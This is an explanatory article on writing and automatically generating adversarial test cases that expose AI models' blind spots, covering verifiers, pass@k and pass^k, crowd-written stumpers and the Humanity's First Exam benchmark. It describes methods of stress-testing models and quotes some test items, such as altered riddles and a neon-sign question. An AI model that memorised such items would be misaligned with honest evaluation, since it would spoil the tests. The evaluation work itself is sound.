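# Automated generation of adversarial test cases for AI models

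## What is an adversarial test case, and what is a blind spot?

An adversarial test case is a question or task written in the expectation that a particular AI model will fail it. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers use adversarial cases to find faults before their customers do, and researchers use them to study how a model arrives at its answers. For years people wrote these cases by hand, including whole datasets of them. Now a second model often writes them, inside a program that tries each question on the model being tested and keeps the ones it gets wrong.

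The search is worthwhile because these models' abilities are so uneven that a high average score doesn't show where they fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest with a question about a picture of coffee mugs. Models from several companies give the wrong answer when asked how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them, a failure nobody would guess from the medal.

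### The basic terms

In a well-known riddle, six people each take one egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed one word, so that only five people take an egg. The changed version has no trick, because five from six leaves one.

Suppose a model gives the old answer anyway and explains that the last person took the basket. That answer is false, not just too clever, because the basket would hold two eggs if the fifth person's egg were still in it.

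The terms for describing what has happened here follow Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, an automated system for finding weaknesses in language models. The model under test is the *target model*. A *test case* is an input together with a way of deciding whether the response is right; here the input is the altered riddle. The *reference answer* is the answer that the test's author holds to be correct, in this case that only five of the six eggs have gone. The *verifier* is whatever decides whether a response passes. Write f(x) for the target's response to input x, r(x) for the reference answer, and V for the verifier, which returns 1 when it accepts a response and 0 when it rejects one. The failure indicator is then

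fail(x) = 1 if V(f(x), r(x)) = 0, and fail(x) = 0 otherwise.

The basket answer gets a 1, and the altered egg riddle becomes a *failure case*: a single test case that the target got wrong.

A verifier can be a program, a model or a person. A program can check tasks whose results are recorded in a database. For example, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state of a business database with the state a correct agent would have left. Answers to riddles need a verifier that can read, so Fascendini and colleagues used a language model to grade them. A person independently graded 240 of the responses, and the two sets of grades agreed closely.

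The indicator records that the verifier rejected a response, so its accuracy depends on the reference answer. In another of the altered riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Monday. In the original, he rides out on Sunday, and Sunday is his horse. The expected answer to the altered version is that Monday comes after Sunday. But a man on a horse called Sunday can also leave on a Monday, so the old answer still resolves the puzzle. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the expected answers, but while grading they found several cases like this and drew up a second, more permissive key. The same response naming the horse fails under the strict key and passes under the permissive one.

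A single failure is weak evidence of a general problem, so the natural next step is to write more riddles that invite the same mistake. In one famous riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, father and son. If they catch four fish and have one each, that answer no longer fits. In another, a driver sees a black dog in a black town, and the usual answer is "it was daytime". That answer is wrong if the riddle says it was night and the street lights were working. Other puzzles can be changed in the same way. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant does better to switch. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a version in which switching is the wrong choice, and several models still recommended it.

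If the target gives the familiar answer to riddle after riddle, the tester has found a *failure mode*, a pattern of error that many failure cases share. For Huang and colleagues, how the model fails matters more than the subject of the question. The egg riddle is about subtraction and the dog riddle is about street lighting, but they belong together because the model makes the same error on both.

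Fascendini and colleagues found this pattern in the models they tested. Across nine models, accuracy averaged 84.9% on 30 original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, and in 90.8% of the errors on the altered versions, the model had looked for a trick. They also tested how well each model could continue an original riddle from its opening words. The more closely a model recited the original, the worse it did on the altered version, as one would expect if the models were answering from memory. But they ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 86% of the altered riddles right. The egg riddle is therefore an illustration, not evidence that today's models would get it wrong.

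A *blind spot* is a kind of input on which a model fails repeatedly although its general ability suggests it should succeed. In the example, the blind spot is the class of slightly altered famous riddles, on which the model's failure mode is to give the familiar answer. If a model fails the egg riddle because it cannot subtract five from six, that failure is not evidence of a blind spot. A tester can check for this by asking the model for six minus five without the riddle.

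The term "blind spot" is older than language models, and its meaning has shifted. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) used *unknown unknowns* for mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence, such as labelling a white dog a cat because its training pictures were unrepresentative. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) fairly objected to counting every such mistake. A classifier that is 65% confident should be wrong about 35% of the time, so its errors are surprising only where they are more frequent than that. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) looked for coherent groups of images on which a model underperforms, rather than isolated errors. The present meaning keeps both the surprise and the coherent group, but a failure is now surprising relative to what the model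 can otherwise do, regardless of the confidence it reports.

### Three aims that need different tests

People who write adversarial cases may have different goals. Some want to find any failure, so they should try a wide range of topics and keep every case where the verifier rejects the model's answer. Others already have a case that exposes a weakness, such as the egg riddle, and want more like it. They should change the objects, the numbers or the puzzle but keep whatever draws the model to the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues built both kinds of search into their system. One mode moves to topics that earlier questions have neglected, and the other swaps details in a question it has already tried.

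Measuring how common a weakness is in ordinary use requires a sample of real user requests, chosen without regard to whether the model fails on them. Neither kind of search provides such a sample.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, shows the size of the difference. One test set contains conversations built around cases that earlier OpenAI models had handled badly. On the harassment prompts in that set, 82.2% of GPT-5.5's responses were acceptable under company policy, so 17.8% were not. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns might break the harassment policy.

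The ratio of the two figures, about 300, does not measure how much the hard set exaggerates the problem, because the first is a percentage of difficult harassment prompts and the second is a percentage of all turns, most of which presumably have nothing to do with harassment. OpenAI also calls the traffic estimate experimental and admits that its biases are sometimes significant. The company does say firmly that error rates on the hard set do not represent average traffic, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning for a newer model.

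An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which developers report an average score. It is poorly suited to finding a model's failures or collecting more failures of the same kind, because its questions predate the model and are not aimed at that model's weaknesses. A benchmark also becomes less useful as models approach a perfect score. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, and that the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes.

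Even a benchmark that a model sometimes fails gives little evidence of whether a particular error recurs. A model that answers 97% of 1,000 questions correctly fails only 30, scattered across every topic the benchmark covers. If one of those is an altered riddle, the benchmark may not contain a second one to test for the same error. It also can't follow up with one, because its questions don't depend on the model's previous answers.

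### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get the egg riddle right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Testers therefore ask each question several times and score the answers with two standard measures. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k are.

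Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering the riddle correctly on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails four times in a row is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so its pass@4 is 99.99%. The probability that it succeeds four times in a row is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so the same model's pass^4 is about 66%.

The right figure to use depends on the job. A programmer who can run candidate programs against a set of checks needs only one that works, and pass@k came into use for tasks like this. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of models that act as customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work where consistency matters. OpenAI applies the same logic to attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks.

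In practice nobody knows the true chance of success, and testers estimate it. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts, *τ-bench* gives the estimates

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With nine successes in ten attempts, 126 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 60%. (Raising the observed 90% to the fourth power would give 66% again, but that shortcut comes out too high on average when attempts are few.) The formulas assume that one attempt does not affect the next. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world as it was. An agent that has already cancelled an order cannot start afresh on the same order.

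The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 helps distinguish a blind spot from general unreliability. Suppose a model averages 90% on single attempts at ten altered riddles. If it has a 90% chance of solving each one, it is unreliable on all of them, and pass@4 is 99.99% while pass^4 is about 66%, as before. If it always solves nine and never solves the tenth, both scores are 90%, and more attempts won't help because the tenth riddle is a blind spot. A single run cannot distinguish these cases, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that many studies of agents report only pass@1, too often from one run.

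Kelly and colleagues measured the gap with families of four closely related prompts, all easy for people. The five best models they tested got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right. These models reached 100% on the family version of pass@4 but averaged 85.8% on the family version of pass^4. They built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so these percentages also describe performance on selected cases rather than in ordinary use.

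### The stages of the work

The job has the same six stages whether a person or a program does it. In the automated version, the model that writes new cases is called the *generator*, and an existing case that it bases new ones on is called a *seed*.

| Stage | By hand: Fascendini and colleagues | By machine: Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a weak area | Famous riddles, which models may know by heart | Neglected topics, or the surroundings of an earlier case |
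| Write a case | Change a few words, keep the structure and length | The generator makes a new question from a seed |
| Establish the right answer | Write a key, then add other valid answers | The generator searches the web or runs code |
| Run the target | Ten separate attempts at each riddle | Send the question to the target |
| Check the failure | A model grades, and a person grades a sample | A verifier compares response and reference answer |
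| Group the failures | Sort answers by whether they assume a trick | Describe each error, cluster the descriptions, summarise each cluster |

Some of the six stages are more automated than others. Huang and colleagues criticize many pipelines for using unvalidated, model-written test cases, so that an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer is mistaken for a weakness in the target. Most pipelines also collect failure cases without identifying which ones are examples of the same mistake.

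## How do people write questions that make a model fail?

People who write a stumper, a test case meant to make a model fail, usually start with a guess about what the model does badly. The altered egg riddle, for example, tests a guess that models recite famous riddles from memory. The writer turns the guess into a question, reads the target model's answer and, if the answer is right, changes the question and tries again. When the target gets it wrong, a second person has to confirm the right answer, because the writer wants the failure to be real and is less likely to notice if the question is ambiguous.

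Most of the studies below date from 2018 to 2022 and used models much weaker than today's, so their success rates are out of date. The studies are still informative about the people writing the questions, including how often they wrongly claim to have made a model fail.

### A live model and several rounds of checking

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) documents the loop in unusual detail. The target model answered questions about photographs and had won the field's main competition in 2020. People writing questions for an older dataset for the same task were told to ask something that a smart robot probably couldn't answer. Sheng and colleagues had people write questions for the real model instead, so that they could see whether their guesses were right.

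Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote the questions. Each worker looked at a photograph, typed a question and saw the model's answer. If the answer was wrong, the worker reported a success; otherwise, they tried another question. Workers could skip a photograph after three correct answers from the model, and after ten they could submit their work without a success.

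Two other workers then looked at the photograph, the question and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was wrong and whether the question was valid. A question was valid if answering it required the photograph and nothing else. "What is the capital of USA?" was invalid because the photograph is irrelevant. "What is the person doing?" was invalid if several people in the picture were doing different things. A third worker settled disagreements. Ten people then answered each remaining question to supply the reference answers, and any of them could mark it as unanswerable.

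Workers wrote 75,669 questions and claimed that 33,074 of them had fooled the model. Validators upheld 28,522 of those claims, so about one in seven was wrong. Validation lowered the model's measured error rate from 43.7% to 37.7%. A confirmed success took about five tries and just under four minutes on average.

Many of the questions that survived are quite ordinary. One asks for the brand of a television, which is an LG. The three models that Sheng and colleagues quote answered Sony or Samsung. Another asks whether someone else took the picture. The correct answer is no, but all three models answered yes.

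Some of the questions exploited quirks of one copy of the model. The copy the workers attacked scored about 10% on the finished test. When Sheng and colleagues trained the same design again from a different random starting point, the new copy scored 26.6%, much like the other designs they tried. The test was still hard for models in general. The best model in the main comparison scored 33.5%, while people scored 91%.

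### One team's hundred questions

Crowd workers rarely publish accounts of how they write such questions, but Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan did in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022). The three researchers, who all had postgraduate training in linguistics or language processing, wrote a hundred questions to stump a model for a workshop competition in 2022. The model read a passage of about 160 words and answered questions by copying a continuous stretch of it. Each time a question succeeded, the researchers had to explain it and suggest why the model had failed.

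The team counted 45 questions that fooled the model and 43 that did not. On ten more, the model was wrong but the competition platform, Dynabench, marked it right. On the last two, the platform recorded a success only because the team had selected the wrong reference answer.

The ten missed failures came mainly from the platform's verifier, which counted overlapping words. Let P be the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and R the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's. The score is

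F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and the platform accepted any answer that scored above 40%. One question asked what a film producer was working on. The reference answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model gave only the title of the original film. If every word counts, P is 4/4, R is 4/7 and F1 is about 73%, so the wrong film passes comfortably.

The team's success rate varied a good deal by topic.

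| Topic of the passage | Questions that fooled the model | Questions written | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Literature | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Music | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Technology | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| TV and films | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| History | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Video games | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| Sports | 8 | 23 | 35% |
| Comics | 1 | 3 | 33% |

These counts are far too small to show that the model was weak at science. Romero Diaz and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to their knowing more about music, science and technology than about sports or comics. They also found it easier to write questions about passages that told a story than about passages full of figures and lists. The rates are probably inflated as well, because the team skipped any passage that looked hopeless and didn't record how many they skipped.

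The team's main practical advice is to begin with dry runs. The organisers let teams try the model before the counting started, and the team thought this helped writers form their first hypotheses about the model's weaknesses. Its own results fit the idea that writers learn by watching a model. When one person worked alone, the success rate rose over four sessions from 0% to 44%, 50% and then 61%. Four sessions aren't many, though, and the pairs showed no clear improvement.

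A person working alone spent about 26 minutes on each successful question, while a pair spent 46 minutes of combined working time and a group of three spent 74. The three writers, all specialists who had spent hours with the same model, also rated how confident they were that each question would fool it. Their ratings agreed only weakly to moderately. The team still liked working in pairs because it was less tedious, and suggested that people write alone and then meet to rank and improve their questions.

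### What pay and interfaces change

If writers are paid whenever a model's answer is marked wrong, the easiest way to earn money is to write questions with no clear answer. Sheng and colleagues therefore paid a bonus only after two other workers confirmed that the question was valid and the model had failed it.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) used a similar bonus to study what people write against a model that keeps improving. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage. Three groups of workers wrote sentences about the same ten passages. One group saw no model, another wrote against a model that never changed, and the third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550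 sentences a round for 20 rounds.

The workers facing the fixed model fooled it at a roughly constant rate, so they could keep using whatever had worked before. Those facing the updated model succeeded less and less often, and they responded by writing harder sentences. Their sentences averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 in the group with no model, and became grammatically more complex over the rounds, which did not happen in the other groups. In the last round, for a passage about the scientist Michael Faraday, a worker with no model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, while a worker facing the updated model wrote that he had at least nine uncles and/or aunts. A reader presumably has to count to check the second claim, and the model got it wrong.

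The harder sentences, those written against a model, cost about twice as much to collect as those written without one, and workers disagreed more often about how to label them. Other workers labelled every sentence without seeing the writer's answer, and Wallace and colleagues kept a sentence only if the first three labellers agreed or if four out of five did. They kept about 70% of the sentences written without a model, but only 63% of those written against the updated model.

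During the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences were better training material. But after 20 rounds, a model trained on the sentences from the updated-model group made 26% fewer errors on a separate test by experts than one trained on the ordinary sentences.

Testing a question on a live model shows the writer whether it works, but not why. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) tried to show why as well. The question writers were enthusiasts of Quizbowl, a quiz in which each question is a paragraph of clues that get steadily easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As a writer typed, the screen displayed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. When the target model was a neural network, the program measured this influence by estimating how much the prediction would change if each word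 were removed.

In the project's worked example, the writer starts a question about the composer Johannes Brahms with a clue that names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model immediately answers correctly. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article and replaces it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein". The model then answers Chopin. A later clue mentions "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", which gives the answer away again, so the writer puts the title into its original German, and the model fails to identify Brahms.

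The new questions did not seem to be harder for people. The researchers mixed 60 of them with 60 from a national school championship and read them to experienced players. The players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the championship questions, a difference that could be chance, and they buzzed in earlier on the new ones. But the accuracy of a neural model that nobody had targeted fell from 54.1% on regular questions to 32.4% on the first batch of new ones.

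Writers said in interviews that the interface was most useful for exposing "stock" clues, which turn up in quiz after quiz. One had used a clue about Kraków becoming a free city without realising it was a stock clue, and the model recognised it at once.

Questions written to fool a simple search system also fooled the neural networks, but questions written to fool a neural network barely affected the search system. The most sophisticated model available may therefore not be the best target for someone who wants to write questions that fool many models.

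### How Humanity's Last Exam was built

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) ran the loop with academics in place of crowd workers. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, organised the project. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions from more than 500 institutions. They had to supply a short answer and a full written solution with each question.

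Before anyone could submit a question, the website tested it on leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no pictures. If the question asked for an exact answer, every model had to fail. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged writers to adjust the question, for instance by adding more options.

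The website logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to human reviewers. A writer who revised a question several times may have made several attempts, so these figures don't imply that the models solved four-fifths of the questions people thought of. The public exam contains 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep a further set private.

In the first round of review, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees scored each question from 0 to 5 and sent comments to its writer, who could then improve it. A typical review took three to five minutes. In the second round, the organisers and the best first-round reviewers chose questions for the exam, using their own scores and the earlier comments.

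Phan and colleagues point out that a question can stump a model without testing advanced knowledge, and their scoring guide for reviewers gave a low mark to "Easy questions models got wrong". It put long calculations in the same category, because the models had no calculator and the difficulty was artificial. That policy is sensible for an exam in expert knowledge, but a tester looking for blind spots would want to keep many of the rejected questions, since an easy question that several leading models get wrong may well reveal one.

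The guide also shows how a writer can make a model fail by accident. Models often answered correctly after someone tidied up the mathematical notation or replaced an image with text. The program that compared answers sometimes marked a correct response wrong, so reviewers had to check that the model had really failed.

Checking the reference answers was harder. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, as it often would for a research-level question. The exam therefore relied heavily on the question writers to give correct answers, and some gave wrong ones. After the release, the organisers paid outsiders to report errors and recruited students to work through a sample of the questions in full.

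The rewards were also unusual. A prize fund of $500,000 paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper. A Mechanical Turk worker who earns a bonus for every confirmed failure does best by finding one trick and repeating it. Paying only for the 550 highest-ranked questions gives writers more reason to spend a long time on a single good one.

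### Writing with help from a model

Writers can also get help inventing the questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early tool for this called CheckList, which combines a grid of language abilities and types of test with software that quickly produces many test cases. People with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

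Ribeiro and Lundberg's AdaTest (2022) uses a language model to generate tests meant to expose bugs in the target model, guided by a person's feedback. The tests are modelled on unit tests in programming, which are small checks that each examine one piece of behaviour. According to *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey of the field, AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. That figure measures what people found with the tool, not how many of its suggestions were good. Rastogi and colleagues followed it with AdaTest++, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), which gives more support to the parts of the job that people do well, such as sorting failures into categories and testing hypotheses about them.

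In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit of such help more exactly. Their workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers. In some versions of the task, workers could press a button to get a suggested question from a generator, called a *generative annotation assistant*, and then accept, edit or ignore the suggestion. The researchers compared 20 versions and collected 2,000 validated questions with each.

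The versions differed in which suggestions the workers saw first. The assistant could start with the questions it rated most probable, those on which the target was least confident, or those on which the target's answer overlapped least with the expected one. A question with low overlap could be hard or just bad, and the worker had to decide which. Some versions also suggested the answer.

Three other workers checked each question, and the researchers counted the valid ones that the target got wrong.

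| Help for the writer | Share of questions that were validated failures | Time per validated failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 192 minutes |
| Live target | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Suggestions that the target had answered badly, no live target | 4.02% | 29 minutes |
| Live target and such suggestions | 6.30% | 21 minutes |
| Live target, such suggestions and suggested answers | 9.46% | 11 minutes |

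(The assistant in the last two rows had learned from earlier adversarial questions, and the one in the third row only from ordinary ones.)

Workers who never saw the target model's answers, but started from suggested questions it had already answered badly, found valid failures at twice the rate of workers who could test their own ideas on it. Even so, the workers with access to suggestions asked for them less than once per question on average.

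Even in the best versions, only one in ten questions produced a confirmed failure. That is far below the 38% that Sheng and colleagues reported, but the two rates measure different things. Workers in the picture study could keep trying until the model failed, while those in the later study could submit any valid question and treat the bonus as an extra. The later study also used a strong model that its developers had trained to resist adversarial questions.

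The validators in Bartolo and colleagues' study agreed only moderately, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model trained on questions from the fastest method did better on two difficult adversarial tests than one trained on questions that people had written without suggestions, but it did worse on questions from other subject areas, scoring 55.2 against 58.8. A plausible explanation is that people who start from a machine's suggestions cover a narrower range of ideas than people who start from nothing.

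### Strategies that writers report

The most common tactic in a sample of 100 questions from *Trick Me If You Can* was paraphrasing a familiar clue, used in 38% of them. This works on a model that depends on matching words, as the Brahms example shows. By 2022 it was no longer reliable. Romero Diaz and colleagues found that their target model usually handled synonyms, even in questions that also used tactics that worked elsewhere.

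Adding a step of reasoning was more durable. One Quizbowl clue says that a building dedicated to this man was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech. The model answered Martin Luther King Jr., but the correct answer is Abraham Lincoln, because the speech was given at the Lincoln Memorial. The speech is so strongly associated with King that a model can produce his name without identifying the building. The 2022 team had similar success with questions that drew on several parts of a passage, or that asked for both what happened and why.

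Other writers plant a clue that suggests the wrong kind of answer. One question about Bill Clinton began with the clue that he had been edited into the film *Contact*, and the neural network answered with an actor, Don Cheadle, even though a later clue, about Clinton playing the saxophone on television, had appeared in the network's training data. Surrounding the answer with other names was less effective. In 2022 the target model was good at picking the right name out of a paragraph that contained several.

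Writers can also exploit the target model's training. Romero Diaz and colleagues noticed that their target tended to give short answers, which they attributed to the word-overlap score its developers had used in training, since that score gives credit for incomplete answers. So they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot. The right answer was a mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean, and the model left out the island. They also recommended asking a question the way a five-year-old would. They don't explain why this works, but training questions written by adults probably include few phrased that way.

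With photographs, the workers learned to ask the model to count things or read small print. Questions with a number for an answer made up 42% of the adversarial test, compared with 12% of the ordinary one. There is good evidence that the reading questions worked because most of the models Sheng and colleagues compared had no component for reading text in images. One that did got the highest score on the adversarial test, although several of the others beat it on ordinary questions.

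Finally, a writer can ask about something that probably wasn't in the model's training data. About a quarter of the sampled Quizbowl questions included a new clue, such as a critic's praise for a play that got the price of a dozen eggs right. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam did this on a larger scale, sometimes drawing on their own experiments. One of its questions asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Such questions are hard because the model has little relevant knowledge and may be unable to work out the answer. A wrong answer is poor evidence of a blind spot, since there was no reason to expect the model to know the right one.

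## Which questions that people find easy do models still get wrong?

Phan and colleagues wanted an exam in expert knowledge, so they gave low ratings to easy questions that models got wrong. Google DeepMind has since made a test entirely of easy questions. Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, has 544 short prompts that ask a model to count objects, read a sign or follow a simple rule. The best models get nearly all of them right on any one attempt. They do noticeably worse when they have to answer four versions of the same question correctly four times each, and most of the mistakes involve pictures.

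### From shared failures to seed questions

When a company releases a new model, people post its silliest mistakes online. Kelly and colleagues started by collecting widely shared examples of these posts from X and Reddit. They sorted the mistakes into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints, and questions with a false premise. They left out requests to generate pictures because they wanted text answers they could grade objectively.

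They then built a pilot set of 500 prompts, adding material from public lists of failures and from elementary-level reasoning exams. The five areas proved too coarse because a single prompt often needed several skills, so the researchers labelled the pilot prompts with finer abilities and clustered them, which gave 23 sub-abilities. One is constraint satisfaction, which means obeying a prohibition or formatting rule that goes against what the model would naturally write. Another is manipulating symbols by rule while ignoring what they mean.

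The team used the pilot set to decide what to test, but wrote new seeds for the exam because a viral question and its answer may appear in a later model's training data. A correct response to such a question would prove little.

Each candidate seed had to target one sub-ability, so that a failure would point to a particular skill. It also had to cause at least one error when five models tried it four times each. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team filtered the seeds in May and June 2026.

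Reviewers also applied three yes-or-no tests, which Kelly and colleagues call "virality criteria". A seed passed on *simplicity* if the task and the mistake were easy to explain, and on *relatability* if people could solve it with common sense or by looking, without expertise. It passed on *shock value* if it would seem absurd for a leading model to fail, given what else the model can do. Shock value is close to the definition of a blind spot, but it relies on a reviewer's impression of the model's ability rather than a measurement. 321 seeds met every requirement.

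It is hard to write a question that tests only one skill. In one public question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. The exam lists this question under colour identification, but a model has to read the words and find the third letter of each before naming its colour, so a wrong answer could come from any of these steps.

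The requirement of one error in 20 attempts is also much looser than the rule for Humanity's Last Exam, where an exact-answer question had to defeat every model on the panel. Suppose that all five models have a 97% chance of answering a seed correctly on each attempt. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%,

so nearly half of such seeds would get through, even though no model has a particular weakness on them. The filter removes questions that the panel never gets wrong, but it lets in plenty that models get wrong only now and then.

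### How easy the questions are for people

Four people also tried the seeds. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of the four answered each seed in the final exam correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Since the score on each seed must be either 75% or 100%, this average implies that about 37% of the seeds got one wrong answer.

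The raters' average is lower than the 96% to 98% that the five best models scored on single attempts. The comparison is rough, because the human figure covers only the seeds and the models' figure covers every prompt. Still, the exam gives little reason to think the best models are worse than people at answering one of these questions once. Any advantage people have would come from being more consistent, which a single attempt per person doesn't measure. Raters who made independent mistakes 9.2% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone who has understood a question usually still understands it the next time, but this is a guess.

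### Four variants and sixteen answers

The finished exam has 136 *families*, each a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. It therefore uses fewer than half of the 321 seeds. The models could not search the web or run code. Three of the 23 sub-abilities have no family, and others have very few. Cause and effect has only two, compared with 13 for constraint satisfaction, so a single bad family would halve a model's score on it.

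The main measure is *family pass^4*. A model gets full credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ are its chances of answering the four prompts correctly, and attempts are independent, then

family pass^4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)⁴.

One weak variant can greatly lower a model's family pass^4. If a model always solves three of the four prompts and solves the fourth half the time, it answers 87.5% of single attempts correctly, but its family pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

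The researchers ran each prompt six times, although the score requires only four runs. They presumably did this to average over all 15 ways of choosing four attempts out of six, as in the standard estimate of pass^k. The published scores fit this explanation. The best model scored 92.4%, which does not correspond to a whole number of the 136 families, so some families must have received partial credit. Under this method, a single wrong answer among a family's 24 makes ten of the 15 groups fail, so the family loses two-thirds of its credit.

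Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On family pass^4, the top five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model, scored highest. Faisal gives 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

On the looser measure, family pass@4, all of the top five reached 100%, meaning that each model solved every family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap. It was 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra and reached 80.1 points among the weaker models, which could solve almost every family but not reliably.

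### Errors gather in a few families

Some of the drop from about 97% to 86% is inevitable, because a model has to be right 16 times. If errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, a model that is right 96% of the time would score 0.96¹⁶, or 52%, and one that is right 98% of the time would score 72%. All of the top five did better than that. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right, according to Faisal, which would give 70% with independent errors, but it scored 92.4%.

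The difference means that the errors are concentrated in relatively few families. GPT-6.2 Astra made about 72 mistakes in its 3,264 answers. If the mistakes were scattered at random, they would have affected about 56 of the 136 families. The model lost the equivalent of about ten families' full credit. If each family with a mistake loses at least two-thirds of its credit, the mistakes affected at most 15 families. With 15 families affected, the average would be nearly five wrong answers out of 24 in each.

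So this model seems dependable on roughly nine families in ten and unreliable on the rest. The unreliable families are better candidates for blind spots than scattered slips would be, although the model solved every family at least once. We can't tell from an average of five wrong answers what is going wrong. The model might miss one variant nearly every time, which would suggest that some detail of that picture or wording causes the errors. Or it might miss each of the four variants occasionally, which would suggest a weakness in the skill itself.

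The concentration of errors also affects what the exam implies about longer jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. The arithmetic is correct for a chain of unrelated steps, where the chance of finishing without an error falls below half after 17 steps at 96% accuracy and after 35 at 98%. But it is too pessimistic for a job that repeats the same kind of step, because a model will tend to do the whole job well or badly depending on whether it handles that kind of step reliably.

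### Pictures are harder than text

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, these included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Counting was already a favourite tactic of the Mechanical Turk workers who wrote questions about photographs in 2021, so this weakness has persisted through several generations of models.

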